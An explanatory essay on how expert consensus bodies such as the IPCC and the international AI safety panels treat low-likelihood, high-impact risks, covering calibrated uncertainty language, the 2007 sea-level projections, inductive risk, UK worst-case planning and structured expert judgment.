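# Handling low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in consensus risk assessments

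## What low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes are and who assesses them

A consensus assessment is a report in which a mandated group of experts states what the evidence as a whole supports, usually for governments. Climate change has had such assessments since 1990 and advanced AI since 2024. They deal mostly with outcomes the experts expect, but also with some that would do enormous damage and that the experts think improbable or cannot assign a probability, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls these low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes.

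Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes need separate treatment because they can carry a larger expected loss than likely ones. Suppose a country faces two possible harms, measured in money or lives. The first has a 90% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1 unit. The second has a 1% chance and would cause a loss of 1,000. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so the first harm contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units and the second contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A report that covered only the most likely outcome could be entirely accurate and still omit the second harm, which carries about eleven times the expected loss of the first.

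### Risk, tails and deep uncertainty

In its narrow sense, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. The IPCC uses a wider definition. *Annex I* (Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues, 2023), the glossary to its latest synthesis report, defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", without mentioning probability. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history written mostly by former IPCC authors, treats the narrow sense as the special case in which people know the probabilities and consequences well. A harm without a known probability still counts as a risk under the wider definition, but under the narrow one its risk can't be computed, so it tends to be left out.

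The tail of a probability distribution holds the extreme outcomes. Climate sensitivity, for example, is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 report on climate science, give a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so up to a tenth of the probability lies outside the range, some of it above 5°C. They have high confidence in the lower bound but only medium confidence in the upper one, beyond which the damage would be worst. How much weight outcomes above 5°C deserve depends partly on how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. When it falls slowly, statisticians call the tail fat.

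Some low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes come from tipping points. Reisinger and colleagues describe a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Past the threshold, the change typically reinforces itself. A change counts as irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the period of interest. For coastal planning, the loss of an ice sheet is therefore irreversible even if the ice could regrow over many thousands of years.

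All of this assumes that someone can specify the probability distribution, but under deep uncertainty nobody can, or people cannot agree on it. The IPCC definition quoted in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* covers disagreement or ignorance about the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any of these would undermine the opening calculation. Experts might dispute whether there is a mechanism for the second harm, whether 1% is roughly right, or whether "1,000 units" is a sensible measure of the loss of a country. The term "low-likelihood, high-impact" also covers these cases, since its official definition includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". The name is therefore a little misleading, because some of these outcomes may not be unlikely.

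### The bodies that write the assessments

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and its authors are scientists who volunteer their time. It works in cycles of five to seven years and has completed six. Three groups cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) define its role as assessing information relevant to the risk of human-induced climate change, and require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". Authors may assess what a policy would do but may not tell governments to adopt it.

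Governments take part at the start and end of the process. After a scoping meeting, the member governments agree on the outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the elected officers of each working group choose the author teams, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience. Experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second. In its procedures for preparing reports, the IPCC (2013) also requires lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support". Minority views on extreme outcomes can therefore claim space in a report, but they have the most difficulty meeting the condition of significant support because evidence about extremes is usually thin.

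According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), in the final stage governments "accept" the chapters of the full report as a comprehensive and balanced view without discussing them line by line. But they "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors, whose role is to keep any change consistent with the chapters. If consensus is impossible, the IPCC's rules require it to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly study of these sessions, calls the summaries the most circulated IPCC products and the approval session the last chance to shape them. So a worrying result can reach very few ministers if the summary omits it, even when every government has accepted the chapter that contains it.

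The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second edition that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback, as did reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate, and there is no session at which governments can remove text.

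That freedom gives the report less authority. Bengio and colleagues warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. "Consensus" is therefore looser here than at the IPCC. The UK government's notice on the procedures of the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) calls for collaborative efforts towards consensus and for objective presentation of disagreement in the wider expert community. It also allows the report to note dissenting views.

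Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. They cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and since 2026 only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. This narrower scope excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, and leaves extreme outcomes a larger share of the report. They present the report as help with an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

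The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the youngest of the three bodies. The UN General Assembly created it in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their task is to synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, with shorter thematic briefs where they see a need.

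This panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so it excludes catastrophes involving military AI, whatever their probability. The panel therefore leaves out some low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes before its experts weigh any evidence.

In July 2026, the panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's members had full discretion over the content and describe the result as a "broad consensus", meaning that members do not have to endorse every point. They commit to documenting scientific disagreements as well as agreement. The panel says its next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

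Agreement between the two AI bodies gives less independent confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would, because their leadership overlaps and they draw on much the same literature. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report.

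### The IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence

Of the three bodies, the IPCC has been developing its vocabulary for uncertainty the longest. Its authors use calibrated language, a set list of terms with fixed meanings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version below. Authors may also use the terms marked with an asterisk where appropriate.

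| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% probability |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very low, low, medium, high or very high confidence | A judgment of how well founded a finding is; no probability attached |

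The likelihood ranges overlap, and every term from "unlikely" downwards includes zero. This matters little for ordinary findings, but in the tail it hides large differences in probability. The 1,000-unit harm in the opening example has a 1% chance, the upper limit of "exceptionally unlikely". A harm of the same size with a one-in-a-million chance gets the same label, though its expected loss is ten thousand times smaller.

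To assess confidence, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge the level of confidence, which rises with each. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, so "low confidence" in a finding does not mean the finding is probably false.

A rule linking the two scales has large consequences for extreme outcomes. Authors should assign a likelihood to an event only when their confidence in that likelihood is high or very high. Otherwise, they should state their confidence or just describe the evidence and the agreement. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know the likelihood. They should reserve findings of low or very low confidence for "areas of major concern" and carefully explain the reasons. An outcome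 of unknown probability therefore gets no likelihood term, and it appears in the text only if the authors think the stakes justify including it.

In the same guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues do encourage author teams to supply information about the tails, which they write "can be especially important" because risk depends on both probability and consequence. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, Janzwood notes that the IPCC had not changed the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

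### The assessor's choice

Someone drafting an assessment can leave out the 1,000-unit harm, mention it in a caveat, describe it, or quantify it.

Leaving out a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome is the easiest option, and there can be good reasons for it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes how scientists lose public trust when they claim to know more than they do, and how political actors can use uncertainty to justify delay. It also reports the criticism that basing advice on a single consensus prediction gives experts an incentive to understate what they do not know. The opening example shows how serious the consequences of that understatement can be.

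The IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, addressed these outcomes with a caveat that non-linear behaviour in the climate system might bring "surprises" and make some predictions unreliable. The caveat was honest and brief, but a planner can do almost nothing about a surprise without a description of its mechanism, size or warning signs.

A description supplies those things, usually as a storyline, which is a physically or causally consistent account of how an outcome could unfold, given without a probability. The IPCC used storylines in 2000 for its scenarios of future emissions. The authors were pressed to name a most likely scenario but refused, arguing that probabilities would mislead when technology and society are so uncertain and people respond to what they learn about the future. Readers therefore got a set of coherent futures with no way to rank them. In the example, a storyline could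 supply the 1,000 but not the 1%.

A harm can be included in an expected-loss calculation only if it is given a probability, but a probability with no good basis can be included just as easily. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for quantitative estimates of the tails "when possible" and qualitative ones "when appropriate", which leaves assessment authors with the hard task of deciding when to give a number. The number does not always have to be precise. In the example, the second harm has the larger expected loss at any probability above 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. If experts could agree only that the probability was between 0.5% and 5%, they would still know which expected loss was larger. A range from one in a million to 5% would not be enough to tell them, and the range experts can honestly give may be that wide for several of the outcomes that worry people most.

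## Deciding which extreme outcomes to include

Someone has to decide that an extreme outcome belongs in the report before experts can describe it or estimate its probability. Authors can include an outcome because there is enough evidence for it or because its consequences would be sufficiently severe.

An evidence rule keeps speculation out and makes a report easy to defend line by line, but it also lets in some minor effects and leaves out some major ones. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) projected that thawing permafrost would add about 5 millimetres to sea level during this century. That permafrost also holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the air does. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Climate change prediction* that no IPCC projection up to then had counted the extra warming that releasing this carbon could cause. Researchers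 could calculate the effect on sea level, but they could not yet calculate the carbon release with any confidence.

A consequence rule selects outcomes by their severity and requires evidence only that they could happen. A carbon release and the collapse of an ice sheet would both qualify. Because people can always imagine a larger catastrophe, the rule also needs a minimum standard of plausibility, usually a credible mechanism. Even then, authors who follow the rule may neglect moderate, well-established harms, and they will still miss disasters nobody has thought of.

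### The ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow faster into the sea. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the floating shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time did not reproduce the break-up or the shelf's effect on the glaciers. Glaciologists worried most about West Antarctica, where rapid disintegration of the ice sheet could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia.

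For the 2090s, the IPCC (2007) projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.38 metres in its lowest emissions scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 metres in its highest. These figures appeared under the heading "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, writing on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007), broke down the projection for the highest scenario. The best estimates were 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming seawater, 12 from glaciers, minus 3 from the surfaces of the ice sheets (because extra snow would fall on Antarctica) and 3 from faster ice flow. The total was 40 centimetres, with no net contribution from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets.

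The 3 centimetres for ice flow assumes that the rate observed in 1993–2003 would stay constant for the rest of the century. The IPCC authors also tried two other assumptions in the chapter behind the summary. If the recent speed-up was a passing adjustment, the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If ice flow instead increased in step with global temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The authors wrote that they could not assess the likelihood of any of the three assumptions, but only the constant rate went into the headline table.

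The IPCC flagged the omission below the table in its summary, warning that larger values "cannot be excluded" and that understanding was too limited to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. Later that year, *3.2.1 21st century global changes*, a section of the IPCC's synthesis report, stated more bluntly that the top values were "not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise".

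Many readers took the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections as upper bounds. RealClimate describes articles that reported as good news a fall in the IPCC's projection from 88 centimetres in 2001 to 59 in 2007. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 88 included a margin of 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice, ran to the year 2100 and used a wider statistical interval. Without the margin, and with the same dates and interval as in 2007, the 2001 figure comes to about 62 centimetres. The expected rise had barely changed, and the behaviour of the ice had become more uncertain. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *climate scientist questions consensus process*, Michael Oppenheimer complained that reporters and officials took the range as the full story because the IPCC had put the limits of the models elsewhere in the report.

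At the approval session, the German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, proposed removing the ice-flow guess from the table. The numbers would have dropped slightly, and readers would have known exactly what they covered. Nobody supported the proposal. One reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the figures quickly.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the drive for consensus emphasizes expected outcomes, and that numbers then fix those outcomes in policymakers' minds. It suggested that where the models failed, the IPCC could have used other methods, such as extrapolating from observations or formally asking experts for estimates. Several IPCC authors replied in a letter, *A Closer Look at the IPCC Report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008), which quoted the warnings in the summary and pointed out that nobody could yet make quantitative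 model projections of ice-sheet changes. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) answered that qualitative statements in the text differed from numbers in a prominent table. Solomon and colleagues were right about what the report contained, but the press coverage supports Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues on how people read it.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews and IPCC documents to examine how IPCC authors decided whether to estimate the disintegration of West Antarctica's ice sheet. In 2001 the IPCC had judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and offered a very uncertain figure for its long-term disintegration. New observations then undermined the short-term judgment, and in 2007 the IPCC gave no estimate for either period. The interviewees agreed that the new data were the main cause. O'Reilly and colleagues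 also found that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

Their strongest evidence comes from other parts of the same assessment. For climate sensitivity, the assessment included the full spread of divergent estimates. The working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it. Since colleagues had found ways to publish an estimate despite limited consensus, no rule about evidence forced the physical scientists to leave the estimate out.

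Brysse and colleagues list four options that the authors had:

- use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their limitations;
- present rough estimates from several simpler methods;
- label the published range a probable lower bound;
- leave out future changes in ice flow and assume the current rate.

They chose the last, partly because the literature on simpler methods was still emerging and had not passed peer review. Individual scientists' estimates soon ran as high as 2 metres by 2100. Brysse and colleagues see the choice as "erring on the side of least drama", a tendency among scientists to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Several of the IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues it was the best judgment possible at the time, and the researchers accept that this may be right.

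Oppenheimer co-wrote the original critique and both of these later studies, so the three are not independent. But Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often disputes the IPCC's confidence, reached a similar view. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012), she wrote that the 2001 report had been overconfident and that the 2007 authors should have explained what had changed. She would include every plausible scenario, even back-of-the-envelope ones, with a qualitative likelihood where possible. *Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly 2009) reports that some specialists called the authors brave for refusing to give a number, while others thought the omission a serious error.

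A projected total needs a value for every component, so declining to estimate how ice flow would change amounted to assuming no change. That assumption was also a guess, and a reassuring one, which makes the refusal harder to defend than if it had left the value blank.

### When a missed disaster costs more than a false alarm

Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes, even when the statistics are the same. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, traces this argument to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who in 1953 compared testing belt buckles with testing drugs. A scientist can reasonably accept weaker evidence that a batch of buckles is sound than that a batch of drugs is safe, because a defective drug can kill someone.

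A little algebra shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose an outcome has probability *p*. If the authors warn of it and it would not have happened, the false alarm costs *F*. If they stay silent and it happens, the loss that a warning could have prevented is *M*. Warning has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed disaster and a false alarm are equally harmful, the authors should warn when the outcome is more likely than not. If a missed disaster is 999 times as harmful, they should warn when the probability exceeds 0.1%. No single threshold suits every outcome, because a 50% threshold would leave out most disasters and a 0.1% threshold would fill the report with warnings about trivial harms. *M*, the harm from a missed disaster, includes only preventable loss, so the case for a warning also depends on whether anyone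 could act on it.

*F* isn't zero, either. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured very high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine compounds, and their chemistry was sound. But the late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Brysse and colleagues describe newspaper editorials that accused NASA of crying wolf, and quote a spokesman who said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The false alarm made the agency slower to warn the next time. In the winter of 2010/11 the Arctic did have an ozone hole, comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

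The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let decision-makers apply their own values. This is attractive for a body like the IPCC, which must stay neutral on policy. Frank sets out the standard reply, developed by Heather Douglas and others, that scientists make judgments before they have a probability to report. They must decide which model to use, for example, or how to treat ambiguous data, and mistakes in these judgments also have consequences. Policymakers may also be unable to use raw probabilities, so someone has to translate them into words. Kevin Elliott concludes that scientists should not "pass the buck" when withholding judgment would be harmful or impracticable.

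Jeffrey's position doesn't support leaving out an outcome, because a minister can't weigh a probability that isn't in the report. If the experts have no probability to give, they come closest to Jeffrey's ideal by naming the outcome and admitting that they don't know how likely it is.

Frank argues that economists who advise governments on climate damage have a duty both to be honest about uncertainty and to manage the risks of being wrong. When the evidence permits both a model that gives catastrophe serious weight and one that barely counts it, they should choose by comparing the consequences of error, which Frank thinks favour the pessimistic model. If that model is wrong, society overspends on cutting emissions, a cost that is fairly well known and manageable, whereas an error in the optimistic model could lead to catastrophe. Frank requires the catastrophe to have a scientifically plausible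 mechanism, which excludes purely imaginary disasters.

The two duties can conflict. An adviser who expects cynical politicians to exploit uncertainty might be tempted to play it down, and Frank notes that this could amount to manipulating them. Frank also concedes a weakness in the argument, which treats evidence as either good enough or not. The quality of evidence is a matter of degree, and nobody has a rule for trading a little rigour against a little precaution. The economist Robert Pindyck objects more radically that the damage models are too arbitrary to use at all. Frank grants that this objection has force and that, if Pindyck is right, simpler precautionary reasoning might have to guide policy.

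Assessment authors have an advantage over Frank's economists because they don't have to choose a single model. They can keep a high standard of evidence for what they assert and a lower one for what they mention, as long as readers can tell which is which.

### Starting from the risk

The climate scientist Rowan Sutton wants physical climate science to take consequences into account. In *ESD Ideas*, Sutton (2018) addresses the IPCC's Working Group I, which covers the physics and reports before the group that covers impacts. Sutton argues that because policymakers have to assess risks, the physical report should be designed for that purpose. In *why climate science needs to learn from risk assessment*, Sutton's institute, the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science, explains that climate assessments tend to concentrate on how likely a future is and consider its impact only later. By then,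 the physical scientists may already have dropped the low-likelihood outcomes that carry the highest risks.

Sutton proposes that physical scientists deliberately examine high-impact possibilities alongside the likely range. In 2007 this would have meant starting from the amounts of sea-level rise that would overwhelm coastal defences and asking whether the evidence could exclude them. Scientists can usefully answer that question even when nobody can give a best estimate. In an *Interactive comment* (2018) during the proposal's review, Sutton shared a colleague's concern that Working Group I would lose relevance, "potentially quite rapidly", if it did not address policymakers' key issues more effectively.

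Physical scientists would need to know which outcomes worry impact specialists and study those, but they would not have to decide how bad an outcome is. This is a response to physicists who might object that judging impacts is somebody else's job, and that a physical report organised around danger would look like advocacy.

The IPCC has moved somewhat in this direction. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* dates the change to a 2012 special report on extreme events, whose authors stressed that information about extremes is valuable even without high confidence. In the fifth assessment, authors made far more decision-relevant statements at lower levels of confidence than in 2007, and in the sixth they wrote a separate sea-level storyline for the uncertain ice-sheet processes.

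### How much space high warming gets

An assessment can include an outcome and still give it little attention. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues used text mining to compare how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how probable that level was. The reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than their probability warranted, and 3°C and above far less often. A 2022 follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, found that the emphasis had moved over time towards 2°C and below.

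This mismatch arises partly because governments adopted 1.5°C and 2°C as goals in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Counting mentions also doesn't distinguish a passing reference to a target from ten pages on crop failure. Still, higher levels of warming get too little attention for anyone concerned with expected damage, because damage rises with temperature. Even if a report gave each level of warming space in proportion to its probability, the worst levels would get less space than their share of the expected damage.

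In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that scientists have dangerously neglected catastrophic climate change. They propose research on mass extinction, the ways climate change could cause mass death and illness, the vulnerability of societies to cascades of conflict and financial or political breakdown, and how to combine all of this into an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They also call for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. They argue that warming could be high even without very high emissions if climate sensitivity or natural feedbacks are worse than expected, and that fragile societies could face catastrophe even without very high warming.

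Their case shows that the evidence rule is circular. Assessments cover what researchers have published. If few researchers study 4°C of warming, the evidence on it stays thin, and the next assessors have good reason to say little about it. The IPCC does no research of its own, but it can help persuade others to fill a gap by naming it.

In a published reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie disputed the claim of neglect. They argued that impact researchers already rely heavily on scenarios with very high emissions, which have become increasingly implausible as energy policy and technology have changed. They also thought false alarms could do serious harm, and gave the example of the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, which they say contributed to coercive sterilisation and abortion programmes. If so, *F*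 in the calculation above can be very large, especially when a warning leads a government to act drastically.

Both sides can be right about the literature. A study may run a high-emissions scenario to get a clear signal out of a model and never ask what would happen to food supplies or governments in such a world. Extreme inputs can therefore be common while serious work on extreme consequences is rare. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". The neglect of societal collapse as a research subject seems well supported. How plausible it is remains much harder to say, and Burgess and colleagues are right that an assessment shouldn't let an outdated emissions scenario stand in for an argument. (Disputes over particular tipping points raise further questions of evidence.)

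### Worst cases that governments plan for

Governments have to prepare for disasters whether or not scientists agree about them, and Britain uses two methods to choose which ones to prepare for. The first is the "reasonable worst-case scenario" of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks facing the country. For each risk, officials and experts describe the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely variations, and score it for likelihood and impact. The lowest likelihood band in the 2023 edition was below 0.2%, so the register could include risks with less than a 1 in 500 chance of happening.

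This rule selects outcomes by their consequences but excludes those below a minimum likelihood, so its results depend heavily on where that minimum is set. The 2017 register included an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain. For other emerging infectious diseases, the worst case was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, which fell into the second category, killed more than 200,000. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had listed emerging infectious diseases as a risk but had discounted the possibility that a new virus could spread as easily as influenza.

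The second method responded directly to the gap that the IPCC left in 2007. The UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave a main range for sea-level rise based on the IPCC's models, and a separate scenario called H++, in which the sea around Britain would rise by 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100. The projections gave H++ no probability but described the top of its range as very unlikely this century. The models could not supply the upper figure, so the projections drew on how fast seas rose in the last warm period between ice ages and on estimates of how fast glaciers can flow.

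The Environment Agency used a version of H++ to plan London's flood defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 project. Its scenarios covered the increase in extreme water levels, which includes changes in storm surges as well as average sea level. The worst case was initially an increase of 4.2 metres by 2100, but planners cut it to 2.7 metres after research suggested that climate change was less likely to worsen North Sea surges than they had feared. The main plan assumed a rise of about 0.9 metres.

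Building for 2.7 metres immediately would have been very expensive and probably unnecessary. The planners used H++ to check that London would still have options if the water rose that far. They set out sequences of measures, from raising existing walls to building a new barrier, and worked out how much water each could cope with and how long it would take to build. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and peak surges, and can bring decisions forward if the river rises faster than expected. It also safeguards land that later defences may need. When it updated the plan in 2023, it set 2040 as the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier.

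## Getting tail probabilities from experts

London's planners could use a worst case with no probability attached because they had time to watch the river and adapt. Many decisions don't allow that, so someone has to estimate how likely the disaster is. If models and past records can't provide an estimate, the remaining source is the judgment of people who know the subject. Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for collecting and combining their estimates so that the loudest or most senior person doesn't decide the result.

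### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a widely used procedure, the Classical Model, in 1991. It tests the experts before relying on them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the steps:

1. The analyst writes seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't.
2. For every seed question, and for every target question that the study is meant to answer, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.
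3. The analyst scores calibration. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The further the actual shares are from these, the lower the score.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel would itself score best on the seed questions.
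6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each target question.

The calibration score comes from a statistical test. For *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, *p* is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bins. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose bins catch 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the answers scores a perfect 1. An expert whose ranges are somewhat too narrow, with 3, 7, 7 and 3, scores about 0.10. With 5, 5, 5 and 5 the score is about 0.0001. Overconfident experts therefore lose almost all their influence, however distinguished they are.

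*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the comparison used the method's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. A later test of 62 studies avoided the second problem by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights still did better overall, according to Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. (Cooke is the inventor, so this isn't a neutral verdict.)

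*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends seed questions from the same field as the target, although these can be harder to write. But the answers to questions from one field often share a cause. If ten questions concern the same indicator in ten regions, one surprise can make a good expert wrong on all ten. In Calleo's simulations of such cases, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

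With twenty seed questions, about one answer should fall in each outer bin, which is too few to show whether an expert can reliably estimate a one-in-a-thousand outcome. The experts also give no values beyond their 95th percentile, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the rest of the tail. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, a study of Antarctic ice loss, found that the projections depended considerably on that assumption.

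### Two climate panels

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about five possible tipping events: near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire, though nine of them declined to give any probabilities.

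The questionnaire defined each event by its end state, such as a "largely ice-free" Greenland. Since an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, the experts judged whether warming would start the change or make it inevitable. They answered for low, medium and high temperature paths to 2200.

Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Someone who thought a collapse possible but saw little evidence for it could answer "0 to 40%" instead of having to choose a single figure such as 0 or 20%. A third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points, and some experts indicated that they had almost no idea of the probability.

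Kriegler and colleagues considered it impractical to score the experts on seed questions in this case, so they averaged the bounds given by "core" experts, those who rated their own expertise on an event highest. They also checked how much other weights would change the result. They then derived a conservative lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. This bound was 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the 2000 level and 56% for warming above 4°C.

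Even the first figure exceeds 10%, the upper limit of the IPCC's "very unlikely" category. But participation was voluntary, and scientists worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias. They relied on the lower bounds partly because asking about a disaster can make it seem more likely.

Ten years later, Michael Oppenheimer, who had urged the IPCC to consider formal expert estimates after its 2007 report, helped produce one with Cooke. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the Classical Model with 22 experts. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, on how many millimetres of sea-level rise Greenland would contribute through changes in snow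 accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge if the world warmed by 5°C by 2100. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for each process.

On that path, the combined panel's median estimate of sea-level rise from ice-sheet loss by 2100 was 51 centimetres, and its 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. Adding the expansion of seawater and the melting of glaciers brought the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above 2 metres. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. Allowing for links between the processes and the ice sheets, which can make bad outcomes occur together, raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

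In 2007 the IPCC's table put the net contribution of both ice sheets at about zero. The 2019 panel had newer science and a method that could express limited understanding as a wide probability distribution. The IPCC drew on the panel's results for the high-end storyline in its 2021 report. The 5% chance of more than 2 metres applies only if the world warms by 5°C, so a planner who wants an overall probability still has to estimate how likely that warming is. The IPCC's "likely" range can, by definition, leave out a third of the probability, and the co-author Willy Aspinall said in a University of Bristol statement that looking only at that range could lead to a poor evaluation of the risks.

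### Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Ice-sheet researchers can write seed questions from existing measurements. There are no measurements of AI catastrophes, and the main exercises to estimate their probability have published medians or means without weighting participants by calibration.

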